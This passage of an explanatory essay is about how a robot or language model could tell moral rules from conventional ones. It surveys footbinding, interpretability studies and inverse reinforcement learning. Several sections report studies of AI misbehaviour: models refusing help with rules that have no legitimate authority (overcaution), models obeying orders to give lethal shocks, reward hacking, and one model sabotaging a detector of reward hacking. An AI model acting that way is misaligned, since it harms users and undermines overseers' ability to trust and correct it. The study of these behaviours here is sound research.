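| Bind her feet | 50 | 150 |
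| Leave them unbound | 100 | 0 |

For the rule "bind your daughters' feet", D is 100 − 50 = 50 under the old practice and 0 − 150 = −150 under the new one. The sign changes, so the rule is a convention, even though a family that broke it alone would have hurt its own daughter. But unlike driving on the left or the right, the two practices are not roughly equally good, because every girl loses 50 under the old one and nothing under the new one.

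Footbinding also injures a girl in both columns, whatever the neighbors do. A learner that examined only the harm of breaking rules would classify the practice as a harmless local custom, like a handshake, and would follow it wherever people practiced it. Constraint inference would make this mistake more likely. Because the families passed up the chance to spare their daughters pain, the program would infer a ban on unbound feet. The learner should therefore check the harm of following a rule as well as the harm of breaking it. This check would distinguish footbinding, which cripples children, from the ban on shoving, which does little harm when people follow it.

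Mackie's account also explains why footbinding ended so quickly once families could coordinate. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet had been bound. In one rural district south of Beijing, footbinding went from nearly universal to practically extinct in about thirty years. A family that refused alone would have spared its daughter the harm of binding but exposed her to the greater harm of being unable to marry. The pledges removed that greater harm by also supplying husbands for women with unbound feet.

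## What language models learn from text about the two kinds of rule

The pledges that ended footbinding put into words what each family's choice depended on, and the robot's log contains no evidence of that kind. Written language is full of such evidence, because people give reasons for rules, condemn or excuse those who break them, and describe how things work elsewhere. For example, a travel writer explains that people in Japan bow, and a newspaper reader complains that something is legal but shouldn't be.

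The delivery company could therefore connect its robot to a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Whether this would help depends on what such models have learned about which rules are moral and which are merely conventional.

### Why text can do what footage cannot

In footage from one city, the moral and conventional hypotheses about a rule gave every possible log the same probability. They don't give the same probability to everything people write. Suppose people who regard a rule as conventional mention in 3% of their sentences about it that someone could allow the act. People who regard it as moral do so in 0.5%, perhaps when they report somebody else's view. If 6 of 200 sentences about a rule mention this, the evidence favors the conventional hypothesis by

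(0.03/0.005)⁶ × (0.97/0.995)¹⁹⁴ ≈ 335 to 1.

The two percentages are invented, but a designer could estimate real ones from text as well, because people sometimes state a rule's status outright.

But people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. Hardly anyone has written that shoving strangers would be wrong even if the council allowed it, because no council has proposed allowing it. People write most about what they disagree on. A large collection of text would also mix the views of different communities, such as the Hindu view that a widow does serious wrong by eating fish and the American view that she does nothing wrong. A model that averaged the two would describe neither community.

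A language model could learn the difference between the two kinds of rule to different degrees. It might be able to name which kind a rule is, yet give verdicts that don't change in the right way when an authority lifts the rule. Or it might give the right verdicts but not act on them. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes the ability to recognize and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and points out that either can exist without the other.

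### Naming the standard

Fairly small models can name the kind of standard that a phrase involves. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a word or two, one better than the other. One moral pair was "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), aesthetics or the quality of evidence. The last group described things that are simply good or bad, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought.

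Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs on which at least four raters agreed with the intended reading: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. They then gave each model five example sentences that supplied the vocabulary, followed by a phrase and the words "is a matter of". The standard a model gave the highest probability matched the raters' choice for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. When the models were wrong, they tended to confuse neighboring standards, such as etiquette with aesthetics or morality with prudence.

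The models might have been responding to topics, since moral phrases mention theft and crying children more often than tents. Liga and colleagues checked this with pairs with nearly the same wording. For example, one can compare driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which endangers someone else, with driving off without fastening your own, which endangers only you. In 84% of such comparisons, the models gave the moral words a higher probability when someone else was at risk.

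### One pathway for both verdicts

A model that can distinguish morality from etiquette might still evaluate both in the same way. To test this, Liga and colleagues traced which parts of each model produce its evaluations. They scored each version of a pair by adding up the probabilities the model gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. The difference between the two scores measures how strongly the model favors the better version.

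Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The smallest Llama model in the study has 512. The researchers ran the worse version of a pair with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. If eₕ is this effect for head h, its share is

share(h) = |eₕ| / Σ |eₖ|,

where the sum runs over all heads k in the model. Using an older set of phrases, they had picked the ten heads in each model that looked most specialized in moral verdicts. They divided the share of these heads on the new moral pairs by their share on the pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would have pointed to special machinery for morality.

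| Measure, across the 14 models | Phrase followed by "is morally" | Phrase followed by "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Preference lost on moral pairs without the ten heads | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on other norms without the ten heads | 28% | 21% |
| Typical gap between versions, moral pairs | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Typical gap between versions, other norms | 0.69 | 0.68 |

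The 97.5% confidence intervals for the ratios run from 0.92 to 1.07 and from 0.84 to 0.96. Both lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had set in advance as showing no meaningful difference. The ratio also stayed in that range when they compared moral pairs with each of the other kinds of norm separately. The heads also matter outside these short phrases. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, a standard collection of ethical scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

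So these models use largely the same mechanisms to evaluate mocking a child and snubbing a host. Without the word "morally", they also prefer the better version about equally strongly in both cases. A designer therefore couldn't use the strength of a model's preference to separate moral rules from conventional ones.

Information about the standard slightly affects the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues found a direction in the internal state that represents the moral category. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. In seven of the eight models, these changes affected the other pairs less or not at all.

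In the same work, Liga and colleagues decomposed the models' internal states into features, patterns that researchers hope correspond to recognizable concepts. Many features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt, which is a reason to distrust some claims about "moral" components. These features were nearly as active when a prompt about a harvest ended in "is morally" as when one about a theft did, and they were almost inactive for a theft without the word.

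These results don't settle whether the models have learned the status of rules. The pairs never vary who permits an act or where it happens. Only 22 of them concern etiquette, and prudence and evidence aren't conventions, since a council's decision can't make it wise to forget a tent. The models might also distinguish the status of rules despite the shared pathway. The same heads might produce approval of snubbing a host once everyone has agreed to skip greetings, but still produce disapproval of mockery regardless of any agreement. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and they completed raw text instead of answering questions in a conversation.

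### Directions for moral concepts

Other researchers have found clearer signs of distinct moral concepts, though they measured something different. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a control they added violations of social norms, citing Turiel's distinction. For each foundation, they averaged a model's internal states over stories about that foundation and subtracted the average over a contrasting set:

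v = mean(states for the foundation) − mean(states for the contrast).

With social norms as the contrast, v points from conventional violations to moral ones. Yu and colleagues report that such directions distinguish the foundations in ways that match human judgments, and that moving a model's state along them changes its moral answers predictably. They also report that this structure appears when a model learns to predict text, before its developers train it to follow instructions.

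This is compatible with the shared pathway, because the models can use the same machinery to reach a verdict on both kinds of violation while holding information that separates them. But the averages of almost any two sets of stories differ. If the conventional stories mention clothes more often and the moral ones mention injuries, v will partly encode clothes and injuries. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by matching the format of the stories and testing the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. However, those labels record which foundation a post concerns, not whether a rule would survive a change of authority.

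Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a simple classifier for each of six moral foundations in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The resulting directions partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the overlap might reflect emotional charge instead of morality. The results on etiquette and prudence suggest that it might also reflect judgment of conduct by any standard, because the classifiers learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not from sentences about manners.

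### Criterion questions for machines

The direct way to test whether a model has learned a rule's status is to ask it the questions Turiel's interviewers ask children, but few published tests do so. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A model can match people on every such scenario and still get the status of every rule wrong, because in ordinary circumstances people condemn both shoving, which breaks a moral rule, and driving on the left, which breaks a conventional one.

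*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) asked participants to compare explanations by people and by a computer of why certain acts were wrong. Some acts were moral transgressions, such as punching a boy in the face, and others were conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Participants preferred the computer's explanations for both kinds, and more strongly for the moral ones. This is evidence that a model can write persuasively about each kind of transgression, but the study did not test whether the model's verdicts would change if the acts were permitted.

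*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) asks models when someone may break a rule. One rule is a made-up ban on cannonballing into a camp's swimming pool. In one story, a child is too small to make a loud noise when she jumps but still makes a big splash, so whether she may jump depends on why the camp made the rule. Invented rules are valuable for testing models because hundreds of published studies discuss hitting and pajamas, and a model could repeat their conclusions without being able to work out the status of a new act. However, making an exception to a rule is different from repealing it. A man may break his neighbor's windows to save his son's life, but breaking them for fun would still be wrong even if the local council allowed it.

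A more recent test, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), changes the circumstances of a dilemma in three ways. It spells out the benefits of breaking a rule, describes the victims' suffering vividly, or makes the people involved close to each other. None of these variations changes the authority's position or the country, though a similar design could.

Even a well-designed criterion question might mislead, because models tend to give way to pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compared how models respond to pressure toward a better or a worse answer. On factual questions, they behaved as if they could check the suggestion against something stable. On moral questions, they also changed their answers, but the direction of the pressure did not predict whether the answers improved. So a model that accepts an act after hearing that the teachers allow it may have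 treated the rule as dependent on authority, or may have gone along with what looked like a hint. A tester could distinguish these by checking whether permission changes the answers about pajamas more than the answers about hitting.

### Orders to do harm

Studies of obedience test conduct more directly. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 65% of the participants continued to the maximum, many of them visibly distressed.

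*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 openly available models in the participant's role. Simple programs with fixed lines played the experimenter and the victim. There were 12 shock levels, and when a model refused to continue, the experimenter insisted, up to five times per session. Each model ran 30 times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs across all models. Most models reached or came close to the final level before refusing, often while expressing distress.

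Part of this compliance came from the software around the models. Every reply had to begin with a fixed word for pressing or refusing. When models refused, they often didn't follow this format, so the program discarded the reply and requested another, which sometimes complied. Deleting the models' comments from the conversation history also made them more likely to go along with gradual escalation. Developers often delete such comments to save money, so the robot's company could weaken its refusals without changing the model.

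It is hard to tell how much the experimenter's authority mattered, because the demands came from someone with authority in all eight conditions. The conditions varied whether the models' comments stayed in the record, whether the last demand included a threat to shut the model down, and whether the program inserted some shocks as if the model had given them. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that the models were partly continuing a pattern already in front of them, which could happen whoever gave the orders.

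*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) varies authority. One model, assigned the role of either superior or subordinate, asked another for something it should refuse. The second model complied more often when it was the subordinate. The requests included mild ones, such as telling a dirty joke, so the result doesn't show how much rank would matter for serious harm.

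In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes a separate University of Haifa experiment that used a version of Milgram's setup with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79% of 80 runs, the model continued to a shock it had been told could kill. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood that they had acted wrongly and obeyed anyway. This conclusion is open to some doubt, because Milgram's experiment is famous and a model may recognize it as a story in which nobody gets hurt. When a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers also told it to imagine being human, which may have encouraged it to play a part.

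If Ben-Zion is right, the models' obedience doesn't show that they regard the ban on hurting people as dependent on authority. Two people might press the same button to shock a stranger under orders, one calling it wrong and the other saying the order made it acceptable. The first has broken a moral prohibition, and only the second has treated it as one that an authority can lift. A designer who watched only the models' behavior would face the same difficulty as the engineers who watched only how pedestrians behaved.

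### Rules from people with no right to make them

Models also err in the other direction by upholding rules that don't deserve it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and came from a legitimate authority. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, its content was indefensible, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it. A neighbor who puts a "no entry" sign on a garden he doesn't own, for example, has no right to make that rule.

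The researchers collected answers from 18 model configurations in seven families. A response counted as help only if the user could act on it.

| Type of rule | Responses that helped |
|---|---|
| Fair rule from a legitimate authority | 4.2% |
| Rule from an authority with no right to make it | 32.9% |
| Sound rule, but a good reason to break it | 22.7% |
| All undermined rules together | 24.6% |

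The difference between the first two rows is some evidence that an authority's standing affects what models do, as it should for conventional rules. But models still withheld help in about two thirds of the cases where the authority had no standing. The danger of some requests explains only part of this. Models withheld help with 59.6% of the undermined rules even when Pattison and colleagues set aside requests that called for knowledge someone could misuse.

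Of the responses that withheld help, 56.5% discussed why the rule might not bind the user. Human reviewers found that the program used to classify the responses detected such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower. Still, many models could evidently produce the relevant reason but didn't act on it, which is the gap Lazar describes. A refusal also may not reflect a judgment about the rule. To avoid complaints, a company might train a model not to help people break any rule, even if the model would classify some of those rules as void.

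Making a model more likely to help doesn't make it better at distinguishing undermined rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped against 58.0% of undermined rules but also against 33.5% of fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped against at most 10.8% of undermined rules. Pattison and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude did best, but no model combined frequent help against undermined rules with rare help against fair ones.

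### Permission during training

The experiments so far change what a model reads when it answers. Developers can also change whether the same act is permitted in the training examples, and observe what the model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. A model trained on the same code showed no such change when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

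Researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested the idea on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task, such as by making a test program report success on broken code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the program 12% of the time.

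They then repeated the training with one added line that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but wider misconduct, by their measures, fell by 75 to 90%.

Cheating seems to teach a model that it is the kind of agent that breaks rules, but much less so when the developer permits the cheating. This resembles authority dependence because the act stays the same and only the permission changes.

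But the resemblance is limited. Turiel's interviewers ask whether permission makes an act acceptable, while these experiments measure how far training on an act spreads to other conduct. The technique also works where no rule is involved. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Nobody had forbidden Spanish, so permission can't explain the result. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

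Permission can also change the harm. A student who asks for flawed code to study isn't deceived by it, whereas a customer who unknowingly receives it may lose her savings. The security class therefore differs from the original training in consent and likely harm as well as permission. The experiments also mostly concern conduct that developers consider bad. To test whether a model's training distinguishes the two kinds of rule, researchers would have to compare permission to break a convention with permission to hurt someone who hasn't agreed to it. If the added line limited the spread equally well in both cases, that would show that the model had learned to follow instructions in context, but not which rules an instruction can lift.

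## Questions and observations that would settle a rule's status

A designer can also get the missing evidence by asking people. The robot's log covers only situations in which its city's rules are in force. To answer "Would it be wrong if the council allowed it?", a resident has to imagine the same city with the rule lifted, and to answer "Would it be wrong in a town without the rule?", she has to imagine a different place. Both criterion questions keep the act the same and change a condition that stayed constant during filming. For a private garden, the designer would ask about the owner's permission instead of the council's.

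### Six questions for the delivery robot

A rule falls into one of four cells, depending on whether an authority can lift it and whether it generalizes. Two yes-or-no questions, one about each property, are enough to place a rule, so the robot needs six questions for its three rules.

| Regularity | Question that varies authority | Question that varies place |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right | If the council told everyone to keep left, and they did, would it be wrong to walk on the left? | Is it wrong to walk on the left in a city where everyone does? |
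| Shake hands | If people here agreed to bow instead, would it be wrong to skip the handshake? | Is it wrong to skip the handshake in a city where people bow? |
| Do not shove | If the council allowed shoving, would it be wrong to shove someone aside? | Is it wrong to shove someone aside in a city with no rule against it? |

In the middle column, "yes" means that the authority in the question can't lift the rule, and "no" means that it can. In the right column, "yes" means that the rule is generalizable, and "no" means that it is only local. Most residents would probably answer "no" to the four questions about walking and greeting and "yes" to the two about shoving. The questions about walking specify what everyone else does because stepping left among people who keep right causes collisions, even if the council permits it.

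The robot should also check that people think the act is wrong. A courier who merely dislikes pushing behaves like one who thinks it is forbidden. Nobody in the log carries a ladder, so the robot's list includes a ban on carrying ladders. Asking people whether carrying a ladder is wrong would remove that ban.

A robot with little time can ask fewer questions. If it starts with a probability of 45% in each matching cell and 5% in each mixed one, it can use the answer to either question to predict the other with 90% confidence. A robot that is about to move needs only the questions about place. From the answers, it can tell that it must learn which side people in the second city walk on and how they greet one another, but that it can refrain from shoving without checking what they do.

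### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot has reached the second city and estimates a 10% chance that the ban on shoving still holds there. As before, wrongly dropping the ban means a loss of 50, and needlessly keeping it means a loss of 1. The average loss is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if the robot keeps the ban and 50 × 0.1 = 5 if it drops it, so without asking anyone, the robot should keep it. An answer certain to be right would remove the remaining average loss of 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.9.

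For the company's vans, a mistake about the side of the road is equally bad in either direction. With costs of 50 both ways and the same 10% chance that the home rule holds, keeping the rule costs 45 and dropping it costs 5. The van should drop it, and a perfect answer is worth 5. In general, if p is the probability that the rule holds, u the cost of wrongly dropping it and o the cost of needlessly keeping it, a perfect answer is worth

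min{u × p, o × (1 − p)}.

An answer about shoving is worth at most 50/51, or about 0.98, however unsure the robot is, because the robot can always wait instead. An answer about which side of the road to use is worth 25 when both sides seem equally likely, so the most harmful act isn't necessarily the one to ask about first. These values are for a single occasion, though, and one answer about shoving would apply at every doorway the robot meets.

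People sometimes give wrong answers. In the table, the assumed probability of a correct answer is the same whether or not the rule holds.

| Rule | Best average cost without asking | Worth of a perfect answer | Worth if right 95% of the time | Worth if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shove | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Side of the road | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If answers are right 80% of the time, a single answer is worthless because it never changes what the robot does. If someone says that the ban on shoving doesn't hold, the probability that it does falls from 10% to 2.7%, which is still above the threshold of about 2% for keeping the ban. If someone says that the home rule about sides does hold, its probability rises only to 31%, and the van should still drop the rule. Several independent answers could change the decision.

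### How far to trust the answers

One study gives a reason to choose respondents carefully. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed American four-year-olds short videos of moral transgressions, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas to school. Whenever a child in a group of 30 called an act bad, a recorded voice asked whether it would be okay if the teacher approved. The children answered "not okay" for 70% of the moral transgressions and 64% of the conventional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

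If those figures were exact, one child's "not okay" would favor the moral hypothesis by only 0.70/0.64, or about 1.09 to 1, and raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.52. The result conflicts with many older studies in which children of this age answered differently about the two kinds of act. Yucel and colleagues also found that the children rated the moral transgressions as more serious, so they did see a difference between the acts, even though their answers about the teacher's permission didn't show it.

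Adults are a better choice, but they also make mistakes about imagined conditions. Royzman and his colleagues found that less reflective people condemned wearing pajamas to work even in an imagined culture that approved of it. A designer can screen respondents with rules whose status is already clear. For example, someone who says that driving on the left is wrong in London has probably misunderstood the question.

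Respondents may also understand a question and still disagree with each other. If 60 of 100 residents say that an act would be wrong even with permission, the robot should record that share instead of labeling the rule "moral". Even if all 100 agreed, their answers would show only what they believe about the rule, and they could be wrong.

People can also disagree about what an authority may permit. In *What bothers the heart*, a study of violence in schools in Kinshasa, most students thought teachers were completely justified in slapping or beating a pupil who was insolent or disregarded the school rules. The students were judging punishment by teachers, not whether pupils may be allowed to hit one another. Still, an interviewer there couldn't assume that everyone condemns hitting no matter who does it.

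An answer can also mislead because the question names the wrong authority. A resident who says that shoving would still be wrong if the council allowed it may think that nobody could make it acceptable, or that somebody other than the council could. Children pay attention to who has the power to decide. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, they accept that school leaders can decide how pupils address their teachers. The robot should therefore ask, "Who, if anyone, could make this all right?" and then ask whether the act would still be wrong if that person allowed it. For the garden, a resident would name the owner. For shoving, she might name the person being shoved, who could agree to it in a game of rugby.

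### Choosing where to watch

A designer who doubts what people say about imagined situations can watch what they do in real ones, if she picks situations that reveal more than another month of watching them at home would. Some inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs select the situations themselves.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that watches the same person do many tasks. Her reward in each task is θ + R. The learner knows R, the reward for the particular task, such as parking a car, but not θ, which stays the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to pedestrians.

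If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose a courier's dislike of pushing is between 0 and 8 units, and the learner can set the bonus for an early delivery. The learner first offers 4. If she pushes, her dislike is at most 4, and the next offer is 2. If she waits, her dislike is at least 4, and the next offer is 6. Three tasks narrow the range to one unit. Amin and colleagues run this search on every state at once, so the number of tasks grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy the learner needs, and not with the number of states.

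Learning is much slower if the learner has to take tasks as they come. In this version it acts first, and the person corrects it whenever it does noticeably worse than she would have. The learner keeps a region of rewards that could be the true one, acts on the reward at its center, and cuts the region through the center after each correction. The proof limits the number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

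where d is the number of unknown values in θ. With ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. The true number may be far lower, but a company wouldn't want its robot to learn about shoving this way.

The courier's choices also don't reveal whether the rule is moral or conventional. She makes them all while the ban is in force, so the search measures how much she minds pushing under the ban. Amin and colleagues put "moral and legal principles" together in the part of the reward that never changes. A learner built on that assumption would treat a parking law and a ban on theft as equally permanent.

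*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) lets the learner change the expert's surroundings. After each demonstration, the program searches for the environment in which its current knowledge of the reward would lead it to perform worst, and has the expert demonstrate there. In the paper's example, an expert crosses a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the learner sees her visit only one goal. By moving the obstacles, the program found all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

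The gains were less consistent in larger simulations. Scores were scaled so that 0 meant random behavior and 100 meant expert performance. In new versions of a continuous maze, the program scored 71, compared with 53 when it chose environments at random and 52 when it watched only one. For two simulated bodies that had to hop or run, choosing environments at random worked about as well. For a simulated swimmer, the program scored 69, but a simpler program that copied the expert scored 130.

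### The two-phase method

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a mathematical guarantee to this idea. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. It proceeds as follows:

1. It watches the expert in each environment in turn, several times over if necessary, until it has a reliable first estimate of the reward.
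2. For every environment on the list, it calculates how much another demonstration there would add to what it knows.
3. It watches the expert in the environment with the largest gain, updates its estimate, and returns to step 2.

The gain from environment P is

g(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)‖.

The matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behavior in P would respond to each possible change in her reward. H is the sum of these matrices over all demonstrations so far, and the double bars stand for the largest eigenvalue. The gain is large when behavior in P depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about.

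After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most proportional to 1/(nm), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this limit. A longer list lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow the improvement afterwards. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts, and that the first phase takes up no more than half the rounds.

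In one test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten environments and 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen. All the environments in the evenly varied lists differed from one another to a similar degree, while the unevenly varied lists included some near-duplicates and some environments unlike the rest.

| How the learner chose | Loss (× 100), evenly varied list | Loss (× 100), unevenly varied list |
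|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' approach | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments carefully helped most with the uneven lists, where taking turns uses many demonstrations on near-duplicates. The version that skipped the first phase did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. On 100 random mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. She then wandered evenly over the remaining squares, which showed that she had no preference among them. All these environments were small enough for exact calculation, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

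### Changing the rules instead of the surroundings

These methods vary how the world responds to an action. To learn a rule's status, a program would have to vary whether the rule is in force, and its reward would need a separate term for that condition. Let a be the value a courier places on any shove and b the extra value she places on a shove while a ban is in force. The ban is always in force at home, so the footage shows only the sum a + b. If the sum is −2, then a = −2 and b = 0 under the moral hypothesis, while a = 0 and b = −2 under the conventional hypothesis.

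Suppose the council lifts the ban for a day. At the doorway, where pushing was worth 10 and waiting 9, pushing is worth 8 to a courier on the moral hypothesis, so she waits with probability 0.73. On the conventional hypothesis, pushing is worth 10, so she waits with probability 0.27. Each courier who waits multiplies the odds in favor of the moral hypothesis by about 2.7, and ten who wait multiply them by about 22,000. Only conduct on such a day can separate a from b, so a learner following the rule of Villin and colleagues would choose to watch then.

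If the list contains no such day, choosing better among the other environments won't help. Villin and colleagues prove that part of the loss in a new environment comes from aspects of the reward that no environment on the list reveals, and further demonstrations don't reduce that part.

A city would also impose different constraints from a robotics laboratory, where changing the environment is easy but an expert's time is scarce. Filming pedestrians is easy, but changing a rule is hard. A council might let a neighborhood try keeping left in one square for a week. It couldn't responsibly suspend the ban on shoving, and a staged crowd of volunteers would consent to the shoves, which makes them a different act. Even a real suspension would show only what people did, not whether they thought it wrong. The robot will therefore depend mostly on questions for rules whose violation hurts people.

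### Reasoning about a queue

People can often answer questions about a suspended rule without having seen it suspended. One way is universalization, which *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) defines as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" By this test, an act is permissible if things would go well in that imagined world and impermissible if they would go badly. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as one of several ways people judge acts, alongside checking for harm and for broken rules.

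*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason this way about queues. Participants watched clips of a computer game in which eight characters lined up to fetch water and one left the line to head straight for it. On some of the game's 39 maps, the water was easy to reach from many sides, while on others everyone had to squeeze through a narrow gap. One group of 49 participants rated the act from −50 (completely morally unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). Another group of 50 estimated how much better or worse off the characters would be if they all felt free to leave the line.

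The researchers also simulated that imagined world. Each character took the shortest path to the water and treated the others as obstacles. The score for a map was

(total time in line − total time without the line) / time the last character takes in line,

averaged over five simulations. Suppose three characters take 10, 12 and 14 steps when they queue. If they would take 15, 15 and 18 steps after colliding in a gap, the score is (36 − 48)/14, or about −0.86. If the water has room for all of them and each takes 8 steps, the score is (36 − 24)/14, or about 0.86.

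The universalization score alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the average moral ratings. Kwon and colleagues then combined it with four measures of what actually happened when one character left the line: the change in total time, the places others lost, the time they lost, and the change in inequality. The combined model's correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the four measures alone. Both figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers fitted the models to the same 39 averages they were predicting. In separate analyses of each participant, universalization helped predict the ratings of 64% of them. No participant thought that leaving the line was always wrong.

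People's estimates of the imagined world were close to the simulation's (correlation 0.84), but they were biased by how things turned out for the one character who left the line, even when the map was the same. A designer who asks "What if everyone did it?" should therefore avoid showing a single case first. The follow-up *How do People Universalize?* compares models in which people imagine the others' moves using simple shortcuts or a more thorough search.

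A robot that knows a rule's purpose could use this kind of reasoning to apply it. *When to Make Exceptions* draws on a study in which 403 people judged reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom. The stories varied in how long the person would delay the others, how badly off the person would be if she had to wait, and whether cutting in would defeat the purpose of the line. One customer had already waited once to buy an apple that turned out to be rotten, so a robot that knew the line was there to share the waiting fairly could let her go straight to the counter without a separate rule for her case.

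Universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to break a rule, is a poor test of whether the rule is moral or conventional. Kwon and colleagues point out that rules about waiting in line blur this boundary, because people clearly invented them but also use them to ensure fairness. Even in clearer cases, universalization counts against breaking either kind of rule. If everyone felt free to walk on either side of a crowded pavement, people would keep bumping into one another, and if everyone felt free to shove, people would get hurt. To tell the two rules apart, the robot has to imagine everyone following the opposite rule, as in the practice-change test.
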